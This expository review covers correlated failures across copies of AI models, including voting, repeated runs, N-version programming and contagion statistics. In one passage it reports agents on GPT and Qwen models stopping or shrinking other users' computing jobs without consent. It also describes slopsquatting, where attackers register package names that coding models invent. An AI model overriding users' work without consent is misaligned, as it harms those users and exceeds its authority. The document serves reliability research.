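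Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents in teams tested the finished software less often, noticed less often that it missed patients, and tried less often to fix it when they did notice. Across the five models, adjusting for these three behaviours shrank the single agent's advantage from 24 points to 4. The adjustment is a regression on behaviour that a language model labelled from transcripts, so it doesn't prove cause. The more convincing evidence is that teams returned to the level of single agents on the sepsis task, in every model, when the manager made one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any file, and also wrote a safety specification for everyone. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably have this effect. In the recommender task, the same three behaviours explained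 much less of the gap.

Each agent behaves differently because others are present, but no agent's failure triggers another's, so this is not contagion in the strict sense. A model of the failure times in a log therefore needs the team's size and organisation as predictors. A model fitted to agents working alone would predict failures in teams later than they occur.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) reports effects that pass from agent to agent. Each agent served a different user, and all of them drew on one resource. In 25 scenarios, agents working for researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single agent serving everyone. In teams of four, 66% of Claude Sonnet 5 agents took any action, compared with 10% in teams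 of sixteen, although the larger teams also had different scenarios. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about 4 to 7 times per run. These takeovers usually went with higher total scores, so a failure for one user sometimes helped the group.

A single coordinator also sees every user's request, so the gap mixes the effect of contact with the effect of missing information. Comparing teams with and without a message channel isolates contact better, and the effect went in opposite directions in different settings. The Opus 5 teams sharing a budget reached 30% of the best possible result with messages and 7% without them. In a simulated clinic, where agents had to find urgent appointments and could read shared patient notes even without messages, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 69.5% of cases with messages and 81.0% without them.

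Cutting contact between agents can therefore cause failures as well as prevent them. Paliskara and colleagues found a narrower remedy in a setting where personal assistants placed group orders. The agent completing the order had often not yet received a request that one user had already sent. When the researchers reran failed orders and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the Opus 5 reruns honoured the request, compared with 45.5% of reruns with no change.

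## How strongly do repeated runs of one model fail together?

Researchers can ask an AI model the same question hundreds of times and compare its answers, whereas economists see each year of defaults only once. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 529 Fermi problems to 15 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Fermi problems ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee the visitors to a conference drank. Each model answered each question more than 300 times, for a total of 2.51 million answers.

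They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1, and one a hundred times too low has an error of −2. They then split each error into the model's average error on that question, which all its runs share, and a remainder specific to that run.

### One question or many

Suppose the true answer is 1 million and a model's answers scatter around 30 million, with one run answering 20 million and another 45 million. Anyone who already knows that the answers centre on 30 million learns nothing about the second run from the first. Fortuna and Bertalanič compared how far the answers in pairs of runs fell from the centre, and found practically no correlation (−0.010 to +0.032 across the 15 models). But to someone who doesn't know the centre, a first answer 20 times too high suggests that the second will be far too high as well. Over all the questions, the errors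 of two runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.906. At that correlation, thirty runs are worth 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906), or 1.10, independent runs.

Repeated runs of one model are conditionally independent given the question, but strongly dependent when the question varies. An operator that has measured the model's failure rate on a particular question can treat further runs on that question as independent, but without that measurement, a second run mostly gives the same result as the first.

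The near-zero correlation on a fixed question is almost guaranteed, since each run makes its own random draws from the same probabilities. Measuring it can still reveal a hidden common factor, as it did here. For some models, the researchers had used different prompt versions in different batches of runs. When they compared each answer with the question's average over all batches, runs from the same batch had correlations of up to 0.65. The correlation disappeared when they used the average of the answer's own batch instead. The prompt version had shifted every answer in a batch together, as a changed system prompt can in a live product.

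More randomness does little to reduce the shared error. For four of the models, raising the temperature (which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word) from 0.4 to 1.0 made the spread of answers to a question about four times as wide but reduced the variance of the shared error by only 3% to 4%. Extra noise lowers the correlation even if the model is just as wrong on average, so a lower correlation is an improvement only if the shared error has shrunk too.

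The 0.906 figure is the correlation between the sizes of errors. The correlation between yes-or-no failures is smaller, just as default correlation is smaller than asset correlation. If errors followed a normal distribution and half of all answers crossed the failure threshold, an error correlation of 0.906 would give a failure correlation of about 0.72.

### The beta-binomial model

For yes-or-no failures, researchers often use the beta-binomial model. It gives each question its own failure probability θ, drawn from a beta distribution, and treats runs on that question as independent once θ has its value. Two numbers, α and β, set the shape of the distribution:

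α = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and β = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ

Here p is the average failure rate and ρ is again the failure correlation between two runs on the same question. After n runs on a question, of which k failed, the probability that the next run fails is

(α + k) / (α + β + n)

This is the rule of the urn in the previous section. With p = 10% and ρ = 0.8, α is 0.025 and β is 0.225. The first run fails with probability 0.025 / 0.25, or 10%. If it does fail, the next run fails with probability 1.025 / 1.25, or 82%. If ten runs have all succeeded, the eleventh fails with a probability of only 0.24%. Multiplying such probabilities along a sequence of runs gives the chance of any record:

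| Failures in ten runs (p = 10%) | Independent runs | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9% | 74.0% | 84.5% |
| One to nine | 65.1% | 24.7% | 10.0% |
| All ten | 0.00000001% | 1.3% | 5.5% |

As the correlation rises, the questions split into a large group the model always gets right and a small group it always gets wrong.

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured ρ for seven open-weight models acting as judges, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each model decided whether proposed solutions to problems agreed with the correct answers. It judged 250 solutions, which people had already labelled, ten times under each of three prompts (52,500 judgments across all models). They calculated the correlation separately for correct and incorrect solutions. Within each group, two judgments that agree are either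 both right or both wrong, so ρ is a true failure correlation, unlike the agreement between votes in the study by Hirsch and colleagues.

On the 150 easier problems, the correlation was between 0.50 and 0.93 in all 21 combinations of model and prompt, so ten judgments were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Further repetition adds almost nothing. For the most correlated model under the standard prompt, doubling the judgments to twenty would raise the effective number from 1.116 to 1.123. The correlation was not clearly related to model size. Zhang and Martinez also asked the models to rate each problem's difficulty, to see whether the ratings explained why every run failed on some problems. The ratings explained between 0% and 35% of the excess variance, so an operator can't rely on a model to identify the questions its copies will fail on together.

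Assuming that repeated runs fail independently leads to serious mistakes. If a judge erred independently 20% of the time, ten identical errors on one problem would have a probability of about one in ten million, so under a statistical model that assumes independence, a unanimous verdict is almost certainly right. Zhang and Martinez fitted such a model, without using the human labels, for 42 combinations of judge, prompt and problem set. Its 95% interval for the rate of wrongly accepted solutions never contained the rate calculated from the labels. It also underestimated the total error rate (wrong acceptances plus wrong rejections) every time, typically by 31 percentage points. The beta-binomial version's interval contained the right value in 31 of the 42 combinations.

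In simulations with a true total error rate of 25%, that version's estimate was almost exactly right when ρ was 0.25 and each item had ten ratings, but about 19 percentage points too low when ρ was 0.9. When runs nearly always agree, the ratings contain almost no information about whether a unanimous answer is right, so somebody has to check a sample of answers by other means.

### Agents that carry out whole tasks

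An agent's runs might diverge more than short answers do, because an agent makes random choices at each of many steps. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, tested this on a small coding agent built on Google's Gemma 4 E4B. In each task, the agent edited the code of a public Python project to fix a reported problem, and hidden tests determined whether it had succeeded.

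Nguyen ran the agent eight times on each of 128 tasks, in two sessions of four runs. The agent succeeded in 103 of the 512 attempts in one session and 97 in the other, about 19.5% overall. If each attempt had an independent 19.5% chance of success, the agent would have failed all eight runs on about 22 tasks and almost certainly would not have solved any task all eight times. It actually failed all eight runs on 83 tasks, solved 10 every time and had mixed results on 35.

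These runs also give the correlation. The variance of a single yes-or-no outcome, p(1 − p), is the sum of the variation between runs on the same task and the variation of θ between tasks. Nguyen calculated that variation within tasks makes up 34% of the total. The other 66% is Var(θ), so the correlation, ρ = Var(θ) / [p(1 − p)], is about 0.66. Eight runs are therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. With these values of p and ρ, the beta-binomial model predicts that the agent never solves 84 tasks, always solves 10 and has mixed results on 34, almost exactly as observed. This agreement suggests that the smooth beta distribution describes this agent reasonably well, though the test is weaker than it looks because p and ρ come from the same runs.

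"Never" here means not once in eight attempts. If the agent solves a task one time in ten on average, it still has a 43% chance of failing all eight. Two modified versions of the agent each attempted all 83 tasks four times. Between them they solved 7 of the tasks, succeeding in 10 of 664 attempts, so most of the 83 seem to be beyond the agent.

Changing the machine made little difference either. Nguyen ran one list of 24 tasks nine times, on rented servers and on a workstation with successive versions of the software that isolates each run. Over all 216 attempts, the agent never solved any task outside the same six. In 93% of the failed attempts on the workstation, it handed in a finished fix that failed the tests, and only 0.4% ran out of time. An operator watching for crashes and timeouts would have missed nearly all of these failures.

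The same pattern appears in much stronger models. In *ChiProgramBench* (Gou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), agents have up to six hours to rebuild a digital circuit that they can test only by sending signals to its pins and reading the response. Each model attempted each of 18 circuits twice with unlabelled pins and twice with a description of the circuit and its pins. An attempt passes only if the rebuilt circuit matches the original in every hidden test.

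With unlabelled pins, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 12 of its 36 attempts, and passed both attempts on 5 of the 18 circuits (27.8%). Solving the formula for joint failure for ρ, with passes in place of failures (which leaves the correlation unchanged), gives

ρ = (0.278 − 0.333²) / (0.333 × 0.667) = 0.75

With labelled pins, the same calculation gives 0.78. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 it gives 0.77 in both settings. In each case, only 2 of the 18 circuits passed once and failed once. With so few circuits, the estimates are rough. If 4 circuits had given mixed results with the same total number of passes, the estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 would have been 0.53.

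Repeated runs of one model can fail in closely matching ways. All four of GPT-6 Astra's versions of an Ethernet controller circuit scored above 99%, yet each failed two tests of replies to ARP requests, which devices on a network use to find each other's addresses. Claude Opus 5.5 passed these tests in all four of its attempts. A single run of Claude Opus 5.5 was enough to expose the fault, which a fifth run of GPT-6 Astra would probably have repeated.

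Older models show similar correlations on database questions. Khurana (2026), in *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents*, ran a system of cooperating agents three times on 100 questions at temperature 0. The table gives the correlation implied by each set of counts.

| Model and tasks | Runs per task | Always succeeded | Mixed | Always failed | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, software fixes (Nguyen) | 8 | 10 | 35 | 83 | 0.66 |
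| GPT-6 Astra, circuits, unlabelled pins (Gou and colleagues) | 2 | 5 | 2 | 11 | 0.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra, circuits, labelled pins | 2 | 7 | 2 | 9 | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, circuits, either setting | 2 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o, database questions (Khurana) | 3 | 38 | 21 | 41 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek 3.2, database questions | 3 | 49 | 22 | 29 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, database questions | 3 | 65 | 7 | 28 | 0.89 |

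All of these values fall within the range of 0.59 to 0.95 that Zhou and colleagues found for programming problems. Sonnet 4.5 had both the highest success rate and the highest correlation on the database questions. When it failed a question once, it almost always failed it again.

### The same wrong answer

Two copies can both be wrong in different ways. For security, it matters whether they make the same mistake, because an attacker can prepare for it once and exploit it in every copy that makes it.

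Coding assistants sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. In an attack called slopsquatting, someone registers an invented name in a public package registry, puts malicious code behind it and waits for programmers, or their agents, to install it. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated a 2025 study of the problem with five leading models of 2026, using 199,840 requests for Python and JavaScript code. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names in the answers were invented, about the same as for commercial models in 2024.

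All five models invented 104 of the same names. Such overlap would be extremely unlikely if models made up names at random, so the names must follow patterns the models share. An attacker who registers one of these 104 names can reach users of all five models. At least 23 names that the models suggested had once hosted malware, which the registries had since removed. After Churilov finished the runs, someone published malware under one of the invented names. The 104 shared names show overlap between models and don't measure correlation between copies of one model, though copies that share weights should overlap at least as much as models from different companies.

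Password generation gives a direct measurement of how strongly runs of a single model fail together. In *Vibe Password Generation*, the security company Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 to generate a password in 50 separate conversations. According to Schneier on Security's *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords*, these produced only 30 different passwords, and one appeared 18 times. The passwords still looked strong, and a password-strength calculator rated one of them at about 100 bits, meaning an attacker would need about 2¹⁰⁰ guesses to try every possibility.

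An attacker who tried that password first would have opened 36% of the accounts with a single guess. The chance that two conversations picked at random from the 50 both produced it is about 12.5%. The conversations had no contact with each other, but they all drew from the same probability distribution, which was concentrated on a few passwords.

GitGuardian, another security company, repeated the test with 40 models from 11 providers and 200 passwords from each. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest share of distinct passwords, 35%, while the Qwen, Llama and Gemma models had between 50% and 60%. The earlier test found a higher share, 60% (30 out of 50), but it used a smaller sample, and the share of distinct passwords tends to fall as the sample grows. A fair comparison between models therefore requires the same number of passwords from each.

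The remedy is to have the model call a program that generates random passwords, so copies get different passwords even though they share the program.

### How far the numbers carry

Errors in a benchmark's answer key can make independent failures look correlated, because every run that gives the right answer to a wrongly keyed question counts as a failure. Suppose a model fails independently on 5% of runs, whatever the question, so that its true correlation is zero. If 5% of the answers in the key are also wrong, the measured failure rate is 9.75% and the measured correlation is about 0.49. The distortion is greatest for the best models, and the same faulty key adds only about 0.05 to the measured correlation of a model that fails half the time.

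Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their questions as possible errors in the answer key, but removing them changed the average error that the models shared by only 5.3%. Key errors can't explain much of the correlation because the models are off by more than a factor of 100 in 30% to 63% of their answers. Such errors mattered more for invented package names. An earlier version of Churilov's list had 127 names that all five models had supposedly invented, but 26 of them were correct, because a package's name can differ from the name programmers use to import it. Nguyen checked that every coding task's tests accepted a known correct fix and rejected an empty one. That rules out the most basic faults, though a test could still reject a correct fix written in an unexpected way.

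The correlation also depends on which tasks the benchmark contains. It is 0.66 across all 128 of Nguyen's tasks. For the same model and runs, it falls to about 0.39 without the 83 tasks that the agent never solved, and to about 0.21 when the 10 it always solved are also removed. Choosing tasks by their results exaggerates the drop, but benchmark designers make a similar choice when they leave out tasks that seem too easy or too hard. On the Fermi problems, the correlation between error sizes was 0.906 on the main set, 0.887 on questions from a school science competition and 0.763 on 15 questions about the number of objects in a container. An operator whose customers bring other tasks therefore needs a new measurement.

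Repeated runs usually measure only the correlation that comes from the question, because the other common factors, such as the version, the server and the date, stay fixed during a benchmark. Nguyen's two sessions were a small exception. Their totals differed by no more than chance would produce, but two sessions are too few to measure a factor that changes from day to day.

In live use, most copies are working on different tasks. Let m be the probability that two randomly chosen instances have the same task, and suppose that otherwise their tasks are separate draws from the same mix. Only pairs with the same task add covariance, so the correlation across the fleet is m × ρ. If ρ is 0.9 and one pair in a thousand shares a task, the fleet's correlation is 0.0009. For 10,000 instances, that gives a design effect of 10, so their failure rate varies as much as that of 1,000 independent instances.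 A benchmark can supply ρ, but m depends on what customers ask, so it can be estimated only from the operator's own traffic.

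## Does running several copies and taking a vote make failures rarer?

An operator can also give one task to several copies and keep the majority's answer. Repeated runs of one model on the same task tend to fail together, so the majority may be wrong more often than the operator hopes.

### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose each of 11 copies answers a question wrongly with probability p = 5%, and the vote goes wrong if at least six copies do. If they err independently, the probability that exactly k copies are wrong is

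C(11, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹¹⁻ᵏ

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of 11. Adding this up for k from 6 to 11 gives a vote error P of 0.0000058, or 5.8 wrong results per million questions. A single copy gives 50,000.

Now suppose that on a fraction ρ of questions all 11 copies share one outcome, right or wrong, and that on the rest they err independently. The vote then fails with probability

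(1 − ρ)P + ρp

The failure correlation between any two copies in this model is exactly ρ.

| Correlation ρ | Wrong votes per million questions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8 |
| 0.001 | 56 |
| 0.01 | 506 |
| 0.1 | 5,005 |
| 0.5 | 25,003 |
| 1 | 50,000 |

A correlation of only 0.01 makes wrong votes 87 times as common as they would be if the copies failed independently. Adding copies reduces P, the rate of wrong votes under independence, but doesn't change ρp, the correlation times one copy's failure rate, so at that correlation no number of copies can bring the rate of wrong votes below 500 per million.

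### A claim of 3.4 failures per million

In manufacturing, "Six Sigma" quality means at most 3.4 defects per million. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that aims for this standard with cheap language models. It splits a job into small steps, has five copies or models do each step, groups the answers by similarity and takes the largest group. If the vote is close, it requests more answers, up to 13.

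Patel and colleagues assume an error rate of 5% and conclude that 11 copies could meet the target at a correlation of about 0.99. Their own formula, the one above, contradicts this. Eleven copies produce 5.8 errors per million even when ρ is zero, so they miss the target at any positive correlation. With 13 copies, P is 1.0 per million and the largest ρ that meets the target is about 0.00005, which means the copies could share an outcome on only one question in about 21,000. They seem to have made an algebraic mistake, because the expression they give for the largest tolerable ρ is really the expression for 1 − ρ.

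They also report that the system achieved 3.4 errors per million in three business uses, including invoice checking. According to their appendix, they calculated these error rates with the binomial formula, so the figure assumes independence and is not a count of actual errors. (For 13 copies the formula gives 1.0 per million, not 3.4.) The rule for requesting more answers can also fail. Even when five copies are independent, four or five of them are wrong about 30 times per million. If those wrong answers match, the vote doesn't look close, so the system accepts them without requesting more.

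Patel and colleagues put the error correlation at 0.42 for copies of one model, 0.18 with more varied sampling and about 0.08 for models from different families. With a correlation of 0.08, their formula gives a vote error of about 0.4%. That is about 12 times lower than the error of one cheap model, and lower than the 1% they give for one copy of the stronger GPT-4o, so voting may well be worth its price here. But the error is still more than a thousand times the target, so voting cannot deliver the advertised reliability.

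### Programmers who never met

Software engineers had the same hope decades earlier. In *N-version programming*, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in 1978, several teams each write a program from the same specification without communicating. The versions then run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes the design. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a Pascal program that decides from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students did not communicate. Each program had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment, and then all of them ran on the same million random cases. A program failed a case if any of its 241 output bits differed from a reference program's.

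Knight and Leveson used each program's own failure rate to calculate how often two or more programs would fail on the same case if failures were independent. Joint failures were far more common than that, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. The same group later traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometric calculations.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation the year before. Some inputs are hard for everyone, so programs written by people who never meet still tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each program independently fails on half of the hard inputs, and no program fails on the others. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent across all inputs, two programs would fail together on 0.0025% of them. Instead, both fail on a quarter of the hard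 inputs, or 0.25% of all inputs, which is 100 times as often. The whole excess comes from variation in difficulty, because the two programs fail independently on any given input.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the argument in 1989 to programs that come from different methods. Let a(x) be the probability that a program written by one method fails on input x, and b(x) the same for another method. As *Builder, Defender, Breaker* sets out, the probability that both fail on a random input is

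mean of a × mean of b + covariance of a and b

If the same inputs are hard for both methods, the covariance is positive, but it can also be negative. For example, half the inputs might be geometric and half text, with one method failing on 2% of the geometric inputs and no text inputs, and the other failing on 2% of the text inputs and no geometric ones. Each method then fails 1% of the time, but the two never fail together, which is better than if their failures were independent. Finding two methods with such different weaknesses is difficult.

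Later experiments with people were less discouraging than Knight and Leveson's. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Cai and colleagues in which better training and a stable specification greatly reduced joint failures. When separate teams make the same mistake, a shared specification is an obvious possible cause. But Shape of Code's *reliability via n version programming* (2026), a blog post on these experiments, says its author knows of no published study of how much it contributes.

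### Programs written by language models

Writing a second version of a program used to take about as much work as writing the first. Language models have made it much easier, so researchers have returned to the idea of running several versions. Ron and colleagues gave the original interceptor specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 entry tests. In a million random cases, two or more programs failed together on 429. If the failures had been independent, the expected number would have been 115, a difference of about 29 standard deviations.

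The programs were good on the whole, and 27 of the 48 never failed. Most of the faulty ones made the same geometric mistake. Two of the specification's conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can often contain them. When the points are almost in a line, the circle through them is very large. The mistake appeared in Python, Rust and Pascal programs, and with several coding tools.

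Ron and colleagues then simulated a majority vote for each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures per million cases fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, which they take as strong evidence that N-version programming with AI is useful. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed only about 0.3 times per million. The 115 joint failures expected under independence work out to about 0.1 for each of the 1,128 pairs of programs, and a group of three contains three pairs.

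The average also overstates how much voting helped against the mistake that many programs shared. One very poor program failed 10,469 times and accounts for 218 of the 387 failures in the average. Voting worked very well against its failures because its two partners in a group could outvote it. The other programs' contribution fell only from 169 to 131. The published counts are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs sharing a fault that makes them fail on the same 419 or so cases. In that case, a program picked at random has the fault 37.5% of the time, and a group of three contains two or more programs with the fault 31% of the time, so voting helps little against it.

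Results from one specification are weak evidence for a general conclusion. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 competition problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Twelve models wrote programs in five languages, and the researchers discarded every program that failed three basic tests. They counted a program or a vote as reliable on a problem only if it passed all the remaining tests. They also measured how much each kind of vote improved reliability, as a share of the improvement expected if failures were independent.

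| Programs in the vote | Share of the expected gain, three programs | Share of the expected gain, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 43% | 44% |
| All from one model | 27% | 24% |
| GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash (best pairing) | 59% | 69% |

Reliability rose from 88% for one program to 90% with three and 91% with five. Varying the language helped a little, and varying the prompt hardly helped at all. The prediction for independent failures treats all the tests for a problem as equally hard, so the shortfall from that prediction includes the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described.

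The best mixture of models, GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-OSS, was 97% reliable, but GPT-OSS alone was 98% reliable. An operator who knows which model is best may therefore do better using it alone than adding votes from weaker models. The exact percentages may not hold for today's strongest systems, because the results come from older, mostly smaller models and from problems the researchers chose to be neither too easy nor too hard.

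Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them made the same underlying error of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. Programs that fail different tests can therefore share a fault, and a new input might make all of these programs fail at once.

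Almeida and colleagues studied a more forgiving arrangement, in which the system fails only if both of two programs fail on the same input. This suits a safety shutdown that either program can trigger, but it requires a way to tell which output to trust when the programs disagree. They tested programs that 14 models wrote for three problems and found that pairs could improve reliability, especially when the two programs came from different sources. The gain depended on the programming language and how the models generated the code.

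### Do different models make different mistakes?

Mixing models from several companies is the usual remedy for copies that fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes. On multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a harder set answered by 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% at random.

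Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement comes from the test questions rather than a shared weakness. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and mistakes in the answer key also inflate agreement, most of all among the best models.

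Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. They estimated from the other models how tempting each wrong answer was and corrected for it. After this correction, pairs of models still shared wrong answers more often than chance, with an average excess of about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

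They also looked for a way to choose models that fail differently. They collected the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well two models' answers compressed together, which indicates shared patterns in the text. The excess was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for the least similar pairs. Differences in the meaning of the answers did not predict the excess in this way. An operator could therefore use text samples to shortlist models for a vote, though the link is modest and even the least similar pairs did not fail independently.

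In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how such correlations affect a vote. Nine models from seven developers judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average error correlation between two models was 0.391, so the nine votes were equivalent to only 2.18 independent ones. Adding more similarly correlated judges could never raise that above about 2.6.

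The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%. After allowing for differences in item difficulty, Kohli calculated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 items; fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

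The usual adjustments barely helped. Changing the prompt or the temperature left the effective number of votes almost unchanged, and asking the models to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94. Using only the best judge from each developer gave 1.93. Methods that weight the judges by their estimated reliability closed at most 11% of the gap to the prediction for independent judges, excluding methods too unstable to rely on.

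The choice of task makes the panel look worse than it might elsewhere. Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagree, and a model that differs from a narrow human majority hasn't clearly made an error. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine votes were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. On a separate set of 1,000 comparisons between two answers, each with a fixed correct choice, they were equivalent to 1.99, and the panel's accuracy of 92.7% was below the best single judge's 95.5%.

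The same covariance affects a second model used as a reviewer instead of a voter. A review fails when the first model makes a mistake and the second misses it, and both are more likely on the same difficult inputs. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one.

### When voting does help

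Voting removes errors that come from chance in the sampling, but not errors that come from the question itself. When a question has only a right and a wrong answer, voting makes an error less likely if a copy gets that question wrong less than half the time, and more likely if it gets it wrong more than half the time. The table shows five models that have the same average error rate of 5%, but whose errors fall on different shares of the questions.

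| Questions on which errors occur | Error rate on those questions | Overall error, one copy | Overall error, vote of 11 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 5% | 0.0006% |
| 25% | 20% | 5% | 0.29% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 8.3% | 60% | 5% | 6.3% |
| 5% | 100% | 5% | 5% |

The third row also shows that the formula (1 − ρ)P + ρp is not an upper bound on the vote error, although Patel and colleagues present it as one. With that row's correlation of 0.47, the formula predicts a vote error of 2.4%, half the true figure. The formula assumes that copies either agree completely or err independently, which leaves out questions that a model gets right about half the time.

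Nguyen's coding agent had mixed results on only 35 of 128 tasks, so a vote among its eight runs could have changed the outcome only on those. Before paying for a vote, an operator can do the same check cheaply by running the model several times on questions with known answers and counting how many it gets wrong occasionally and how many it gets wrong almost always.

Voting works better on open questions with many possible answers, because the wrong votes can split. If 40% of copies give the right answer and three wrong answers get 20% each, the right one will win with enough copies even though most copies are wrong. This requires errors to be spread across different answers, but Kim and colleagues found that models often converge on the same wrong one.

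More copies can also help if each has different information. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, tested this in more than 20,000 calls to a language model that extracted evidence from invented documents. When a method treated every report as independent, its ranges contained the true value 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32 reports on the same evidence. This overconfidence disappeared when Bara kept the number of reports fixed but drew them from 16 separate sources. Bara also proved that, in general, nobody can tell from the reports alone whether they come from one source or many, so the operator has to record what each copy read.

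A split vote marks an item the panel is more likely to get wrong. In Kohli's experiment, the panel was right on 90.9% of the items on which all nine judges agreed and on 63.1% of the others. An operator who sent the split decisions to a person would catch many of the panel's errors, but two-thirds of the items would need checking. This would miss the errors on which every judge agreed. Only a check that does not rely on the same models, such as running the code or looking up the record, can find those.

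## Do failures become more correlated under stress?

Most estimates of correlation come from ordinary conditions, because researchers run benchmarks on machines that work normally and default records contain few bad years. But banks and operators need their reserves when conditions are bad. If failures cluster more strongly then, these estimates are too low. Economists have studied the question mainly with share prices, which move every day and so provide data from both calm and turbulent periods.

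### A bigger shock can look like a stronger link

After the Hong Kong stock market crashed in October 1997, markets around the world moved with it far more closely than before. In *No Contagion, Only Interdependence* (1999), Forbes and Rigobon showed that this can happen even if the link between two markets hasn't changed.

Let x be the daily return in Hong Kong and let y = 0.5x + e be the return in another market, where e is the effect of that market's own local news. On calm days x has a variance of 1 and e has a variance of 0.75, so the variance of y is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 and the correlation between x and y is 0.5. Now suppose a crisis quadruples the variance of x and changes nothing else. The covariance rises to 0.5 × 4 = 2 and the variance of y rises to 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 = 1.75, so the correlation rises to 2 / √(4 × 1.75), or about 0.76. The second market still responds to Hong Kong by the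 same factor of 0.5, and the correlation is higher only because local news now accounts for a smaller share of the variance in y.

If δ is the relative increase in the variance of x (here 3) and ρ is the true correlation, the measured correlation is

ρ* = ρ × √[(1 + δ) / (1 + δρ²)]

An analyst who knows δ can reverse the calculation:

ρ = ρ* / √[1 + δ(1 − ρ*²)]

Forbes and Rigobon compared Hong Kong with 27 other markets. They treated the month from 17 October 1997 as the crisis and the period from January 1996 until then as calm. The table gives some of these markets' correlations with Hong Kong.

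| Market | Calm period | Crisis, as measured | Crisis, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| France | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Italy | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Netherlands | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Average of all markets | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.32 |

They defined contagion as a significant rise in correlation after a shock, whereas for defaults it means that one failure helps to cause another. They found contagion in 15 markets using the measured correlations, but only in Italy using the corrected ones. Their tests of the 1994 Mexican crisis and the 1987 American crash gave similar results.

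The paper's title is stronger than these figures support. The corrected correlation was higher in the crisis than in the calm period for 18 of the 27 markets, and it more than doubled in France and Spain. A month of data is too short to establish such rises, since the standard errors of the corrected crisis correlations ran from 0.16 to 0.33. The test was also strict because, judging by the published figures, it divided each rise by the sum of two standard errors. The usual formula for a difference gives a smaller divisor, and with it Spain's rise would have been significant as well as Italy's.

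The correction also assumes that no unobserved factor moves both markets and that the second market doesn't influence the first. In *Some Contagion, Some Interdependence*, Corsetti, Pericoli and Sbracia used a more general test that allows for shocks specific to Hong Kong. For plausible sizes of those shocks, they found contagion in 5 of 17 countries. Rigobon's later review, *Contagion, spillover and interdependence*, notes that omitted variables and influence in both directions, combined with changing volatility, produce a bias that varies over time. The formula therefore shows that a rise in measured correlation is weak evidence of a stronger link, but it can't prove that the link stayed the same.

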